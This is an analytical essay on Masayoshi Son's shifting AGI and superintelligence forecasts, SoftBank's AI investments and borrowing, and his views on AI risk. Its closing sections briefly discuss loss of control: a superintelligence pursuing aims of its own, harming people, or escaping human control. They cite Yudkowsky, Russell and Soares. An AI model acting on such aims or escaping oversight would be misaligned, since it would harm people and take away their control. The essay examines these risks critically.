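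Son could still be right. If all the companies in an industry save the same hours, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, and a company that saved nothing could still fall behind. Testing this would require comparing similar companies with and without AI, which these surveys do not do. Three years is also a short time, since the internet took much longer to change the ranking of the world's largest companies. However, about 20% of the companies using AI told Teikoku Databank that the gap in ability and performance had already widened between employees who used it well and those who could not.

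### What SoftBank stood to gain

Son was an AI investor speaking to SoftBank's customers. If they took his advice, SoftBank Corp. could sell them AI services, which the conference also promoted. SoftBank (2023) described an exhibition of more than 80 booths, including a popular display called "SoftBank AI Solution". The group later extended this business with OpenAI, and heise online's *Softbank CEO cooperates with OpenAI and believes in AGI soon* reported on their joint system for companies, Cristal intelligence.

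SoftBank had been preparing for a larger bet since June 2023, when Son told shareholders that the time for a 反転攻勢 ("counter-offensive") was near, after a year of cutting investment and building up cash. Shin reported that SoftBank had lost nearly $7 billion in the financial year but held $35 billion in cash, after selling almost all its Alibaba shares. In his July message, Son wrote that leading the AI revolution would bring "substantial growth" in the group's profits.

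Son called Arm the core company for speeding up AI's development, and he also used it to support his forecast. He told the June meeting that he had worked out from Arm's plans for future chips that AI could reach 10,000 times humanity's combined intelligence, though the transcript contains no calculation. In September, SoftBank sold about a tenth of Arm for $5.12 billion, by Goto's figures, and kept most of the rest. Three weeks later, Son forecast a future that would need enormous numbers of chips, which gave any investors he convinced a reason to pay more for Arm's shares.

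Son's aim to make SoftBank the group that uses AI most in the world was partly about image. Goto said he wanted people to think of SoftBank first when they heard "AI". The staff contest served the same aim. Employees submitted about 52,000 ideas in ten days in May and June 2023, roughly half the total that Son announced in the speech. Each round had 25 million yen in prize money, with ten million for the winner and something for everyone down to about 3,000th place. The prizes gave staff a strong incentive to send in ideas, so the totals are better evidence of participation than of how much SoftBank used AI.

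SoftBank also invested in AI. Goto reported investments of $1.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the two quarters to September 2023, two to three times the quarterly amount a year earlier. The companies he highlighted included Stack AV, which develops self-driving trucks, and Balyo, which makes driverless forklifts. Both worked in logistics, one of the industries Son expected AGI to transform.

None of this refutes his argument. Someone who sincerely expected AGI within ten years would buy AI companies and urge others to prepare, as Son did. Whether the advice is good does not depend on who gives it. BlackBerry also had a commercial interest, since it recommended its own device-control software in the press release about the bans, but that does not make its survey false.

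Son's investments suggest that he believed what he said, but he had backed strong beliefs with money before. At the June meeting, he called his investment in the office-rental company WeWork a stain on his life and admitted that he had gone ahead even though colleagues had repeatedly told him to stop.

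## Son's later statements on superintelligence, from 2024 to 2026

On 21 June 2024, less than nine months after the 2023 speech, Son told SoftBank Group's shareholders to expect AGI within three to five years and ASI in about ten, about nine years earlier than he had forecast in the speech. He also said he had been born to make ASI a reality. Since then he has invested $64.6 billion of SoftBank's money in OpenAI, some of it borrowed, and has begun to speak about the dangers of superintelligence as well as its promise.

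### An earlier date

According to SoftBank Group's transcript, Son told the meeting that he had chosen this goal on 11 June 2023 and had kept quiet about it for a year while he worked out whether SoftBank could reach it. He had therefore already privately made ASI SoftBank's purpose when he told the group's customers in October 2023 that it was twenty years away. He now described everything SoftBank had done before as a "warm up", according to China Daily's *SoftBank CEO talks up artificial super intelligence ambitions* (2024).

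Son gave the shareholders no calculation for the new date. He said the hardest part of the problem had become clear to him at 4 a.m. that day, and he asked them not to press him on why.

In Son's account of how ASI would come about, human geniuses had driven progress for 200,000 years by stimulating one another. Once AGI existed, AGI systems would do the same among themselves, but much faster, and ASI would be a great many of them linked like the nerve cells in a brain. This is a better argument than the goldfish comparison because it gives a reason for progress to speed up, since AI that can do AI research is no longer limited by the number of human researchers. But it doesn't establish how much faster progress would be. Intelligence would have to double every six to eight months to go from ten times the human level to ten thousand times in the five to seven years left after AGI, compared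 with about once a year on the 2023 timetable. The supply of chips and electricity might not keep up. In *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, a letter to investors dated the day of the meeting, Son (2024) named power shortages as possibly the biggest bottleneck.

### From all humanity to one genius

In 2023 Son compared ASI with the combined intelligence of humanity, but in 2024 he compared it with that of one person. At the 2024 meeting he said it would be どの天才よりも1万倍賢い, "ten thousand times cleverer than any genius", and added that he did not mean the equivalent of ten thousand people. Fortune (2024) also reported a comparison with the most intelligent person. In Riyadh that October he compared ASI with "a human brain", according to The Star's *SoftBank's Son says artificial super intelligence to exist by 2035* (2024).

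The Japanese original of Son's letter, SoftBank Group's *人類の進化のためにASI（人工超知能）を実現* (2024), uses the phrase 人類の叡智の1万倍, "ten thousand times the wisdom of humanity", very close to his 2023 wording. The English version uses "human wisdom" in some places and "humans" in another.

Son probably thought the difference mattered little. He told the shareholders that he had set the figure of ten thousand himself, that they would not find it on Wikipedia, and that a hundred would do just as well, since people would be no match for ASI either way. The smaller yardstick makes the forecast easier to fulfil, though it does fit the goldfish comparison, which always set one animal against one person.

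Son's definition of AGI changed more. In 2023 he said AGI would be ten times as intelligent as all humanity. In June 2024 he said it would be one to ten times as smart as humans, Quartz reported, and in his letter he described it as at most equal to a human genius. He told the meeting that AGI would remain within the human range, so society would not have to change much. Eight months earlier he had told companies that AGI would transform every industry and that those without it would be left behind. He was also inconsistent within the 2024 speech, since he said that AGI would overtake the wisdom of all humanity in less than ten years.

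His forecast of AGI in three to five years therefore gives an earlier date than his 2023 prediction, but the main difference is that it predicts a less capable AI, close to what other people mean by AGI.

| Date | Occasion | AGI | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | SoftBank World | within 10 years, 10 times all humanity | in 20 years, 10,000 times all humanity |
| 21 June 2024 | shareholders' meeting | in 3 to 5 years, 1 to 10 times a human | in about 10 years, 10,000 times any genius |
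| 21 June 2024 | letter to investors | in under 10 years, equal to a genius | in about 10 years, 10,000 times human wisdom |
| October 2024 | SoftBank World | no date reported | within 10 years, 10,000 times human intellect |
| 29 October 2024 | Riyadh conference | no date reported | by 2035, 10,000 times a human brain |
| January 2025 | White House | "very, very soon" | after AGI |
| 24 June 2026 | shareholders' meeting | no date reported | 10,000 times human intelligence, no date reported |

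The wording for SoftBank World 2024 comes from a post on the forum StartupTalky. Ten years from the June meeting would be 2034, but AI News (2024) already reported the dates as 2030 for AGI and 2035 for ASI, and Son used 2035 in Riyadh.

He has kept roughly to that timetable. At the shareholders' meeting in June 2025, he said he wanted SoftBank to become the leading platform provider for ASI within ten years. At SoftBank World the following month, he announced a plan for a billion AI agents inside the group, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. In June 2026 he still defined ASI as ten thousand times human intelligence, according to ETtoday's *革命才剛開始！孫正義：說AI將泡沫化是對人工智慧的褻瀆* (2026).

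### Forecasts in dollars and watts

At SoftBank World on 14 July 2026, Son forecast that AI would account for 20% of GDP, according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンクG孫会長「GDPの20％がAI関連に」、SoftBank Worldで15年後のAIビジョンを語る* (2026). Ifeng's *软银孙正义公开嘲讽“AI反对论”* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds that by 2040 AI would contribute $46 trillion to the world economy and earn half that in yearly profit. Trillions of agents and billions of humanoid robots would run on data centres drawing three terawatts, about a third of the world's current generating capacity. All this would need $5 trillion of investment a year, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars.

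Anyone will be able to check these figures in 2040, unlike a forecast expressed as a multiple of human intelligence. They are also surprisingly modest. If $46 trillion is a fifth of the world economy, the whole would be about $230 trillion, roughly twice its size in 2025. Doubling in fifteen years takes growth of between 4% and 5% a year, and in current dollars the world economy has grown about that fast since 2000. By Son's dates, ASI would have been in use for five years by 2040. Either his economic forecast was cautious, or he expects an intelligence ten thousand times greater than a person's to have little effect on the growth rate.

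Son's advice to companies had hardly changed since 2023, but he gave it more rudely. He compared opponents of AI to people who rejected cars and aeroplanes, and said that condemning AI was like spitting at the sky. He again criticized Japanese business leaders for failing to build giants in the internet age. He said that a company president too modest to aim for first place in the industry within fifteen years, with AI's help, should step aside.

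### What SoftBank has committed

In January 2025 Son appeared at the White House with President Donald Trump to announce Stargate, a venture with OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. It planned to spend $500 billion on data centres in the United States over four years, with Son as chairman.

SoftBank began investing in OpenAI in 2024. Son told that year's shareholders' meeting that he had been ready to invest a trillion yen before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose Microsoft's money instead. By October 2026, SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion for roughly 13% of the company (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be*). Nearly half of that was a single $30 billion commitment, which SoftBank finished paying that month.

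OpenAI is one part of a wider plan. In June 2026 Son told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to be the world's clear leader in four areas, according to RYT9, a Thai news site that cites Kyodo:

- In AI models, SoftBank relies on its stake in OpenAI.
- In chips, it has Arm, which launched its first mass-produced AI processor in March 2026, and Ampere Computing, an American chip designer that SoftBank bought in 2025.
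- In infrastructure, it is building data centres in the United States and Europe, and hopes to bring more to Japan with the help of the Tokyo Electric Power Company.
- In robots, it has begun production at what it calls a "Physical AI Plant", where Son said robots would make robots on a large scale.

The details on chips come from 金融界's *向ASI狂奔！孙正义：再干15年，目标1000万亿日元* (2026), and those on robots and Japanese data centres from ETtoday.

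SoftBank has borrowed heavily to pay for all this. In July 2026 it was reportedly planning a bond of up to $60 billion, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank lines up a new $60bn bond to keep its OpenAI bet* (2026). In September it took out a two-year loan of $11.9 billion from about 20 banks, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). The same month it issued $11.1 billion of bonds in dollars and euros, according to KSL's *SoftBank issues $11.1 billion in bonds in OpenAI financing push*. The two September borrowings total $23 billion, more than a third of what SoftBank has put into OpenAI.

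The bonds were junk bonds, which pay more interest because rating agencies consider the borrower riskier. SoftBank promised its highest yields ever on them, a sign of pressure on Son to show returns, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026). Ifeng reported that investors also worried about SoftBank's rising debt and a possible delay to OpenAI's stock-market listing.

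Son had sounded relaxed about debt in June 2024. He told shareholders that SoftBank owed less than 10% of the value of its holdings and would stay below 25%, and that business worries no longer kept him awake. But that percentage can rise without any new borrowing if the holdings lose value. If a group owes 20 on holdings worth 100 and they lose a third of their value, its debt rises from 20% to 30% of what they are worth. Until OpenAI lists, its shares have no daily market price, and SoftBank can't easily sell a large block of them to repay a lender.

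Even if Son is right about ASI in 2035, he could still run short of cash, because the September loan falls due in 2028.

### "Blasphemy against AI"

Son has mostly dismissed talk of a bubble. "I think it's blasphemy against AI if you say it's a bubble," he told the June 2026 meeting (AsiaOne, *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son*, 2026). Three weeks later, at SoftBank World, he called such talk "absurd" (Stanciuc, *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, 2026). He has also described people who raise the question as "not smart enough, period" (Stanciuc, *SoftBank’s Son says calling AI a bubble is ‘an insult’*, 2026).

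Son's argument against a bubble is that AI is much bigger than the dot-com boom. He told CNBC in June 2026 that the AI revolution was probably 50 times bigger and could run for 50 to 100 years. Even if he is right, there could still be a bubble, because investors can overpay for a technology that goes on to change the world. Son himself lost most of his fortune when shares in internet companies collapsed in 2000, although the internet did change the world.

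Son can also point to SoftBank's record. Its net asset value (its holdings minus its debt) rose from about 0.2 trillion yen in 1994 to 2.7 trillion in 2010 and 74 trillion in 2026, according to 金融界. Son wants it to reach 1,000 trillion by 2042, which would take growth of about 18% a year for 16 years. It grew about that fast from 1994 to 2010 and faster from 2010 to 2026, but largely through a few enormous successes such as Alibaba and Arm. SoftBank would now need successes more than ten times as large.

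At 68, Son asked shareholders for another 10 to 15 years in charge.

### Pets, owners and the wrong hands

In 2024 Son was still much more worried about people misusing AI than about people losing control of it.

Son gave his fullest account of why ASI would be kind when he answered shareholders' questions in June 2024. One asked whether ASI could have aspirations. Son replied that dogs and cats have feelings, that these come from neurons connecting in their brains, and that ASI, with far more neurons, was bound to have feelings too. He said these would in time develop into something like compassion. Another asked whether ASI could end war. Son thought it could, and said he was more afraid of a few particular people with nuclear weapons than of ASI, which he believed would be wise enough to protect humanity.

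This goes further than his 2023 claim that AI is a friend because it offers a reason, though not a good one. Even if more neurons did bring deeper feelings, the argument doesn't show that those feelings would be for people. Humans have vastly more neurons than fish, but they keep some fish as pets and eat others.

In Seoul in December 2025, Son told South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, that people would be like fish beside ASI. He suggested that they need not worry, because ASI would not eat them and would treat them more like pets. The Standard's headline about humans and fish referred to this conversation.

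AI researchers had rejected this sort of reassurance well before he offered it. In a 2008 paper on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI could destroy people without hating them or wanting to eat them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer species that mostly wishes them no harm. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence would probably have strange aims of its own and no reason to keep people around.

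Being a pet would also be a poor outcome even if the owner were kind, because owners decide where their pets live, whether they breed and when a vet puts them down. Son presented this future as comforting, although people in it would have lost control of their lives.

On 4 October 2026, three years to the day after the SoftBank World speech, Son sounded more worried. At an event in Kyoto with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, he said that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous" and that countries had to build trust to control the threat. "We don't have any more luxury of having human fight against human," he said. According to Constantin, Bloomberg called the warning uncharacteristic and linked it to recent security breaches by AI models.

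"The wrong hands" refers to misuse, but two Chinese accounts of Bloomberg's report suggest that Son had more than misuse in mind. Wallstreetcn's *一向力挺AI的孙正义突然警告* (2026) reports that he described the threat from powerful AI models as far graver than conflict among humans, and Ifeng's *软银集团孙正义罕见发出AI安全警告，呼吁各国携手应对威胁* (2026) reports that he urged countries to face that threat together. The comparison with human conflict naturally suggests a threat from the AI itself, but the wording is second-hand and would also fit people using very powerful models as weapons.

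Son does not seem to have proposed a treaty, an inspection regime or any limit on development. Kratsios was in Kyoto to launch a 17-country declaration on speeding up science. Constantin observed that the words "artificial intelligence" never appear in it.

In a video interview that nextbigwhat's *Masayoshi Son* (2026) summarized nine days later, Son responded to the risks of AI by calling for faster development, because he believed technology would solve the problems it caused. He said "good" AI agents would deal with cyberattacks and misbehaviour, and society would make rules for AI as it had for cars.

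Wanting faster development can be consistent with the Kyoto warning. Someone who fears that criminals will get hold of superintelligence may reasonably want responsible people to have it first, and defenders with good agents could find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Faster development is harder to reconcile with Son's appeal for trust between countries, since each government would have a reason to hurry to build superintelligence before the others.

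The plan is much weaker against loss of control. Good agents help only if their makers know how to build an agent that stays good when it is smarter than they are, and a faster schedule leaves less time to learn how. The comparison with cars has the same weakness, because traffic rules rely on a driver who controls the car and police who can stop the driver. Those rules also took decades to develop, whereas Son expects ASI in about nine years.

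Son's statements in Seoul and Kyoto are the hardest to reconcile. In Seoul he described ASI as the owner and people as its pets, but in Kyoto he described it as something that could be in the right or wrong hands. An intelligence as far above people as people are above goldfish might not stay under anyone's control. Son could say that AI will begin as a tool and become independent later, so that the danger is misuse now and loss of control later. He would then have to explain how people should keep control during the change, or why they should be content to give it up.
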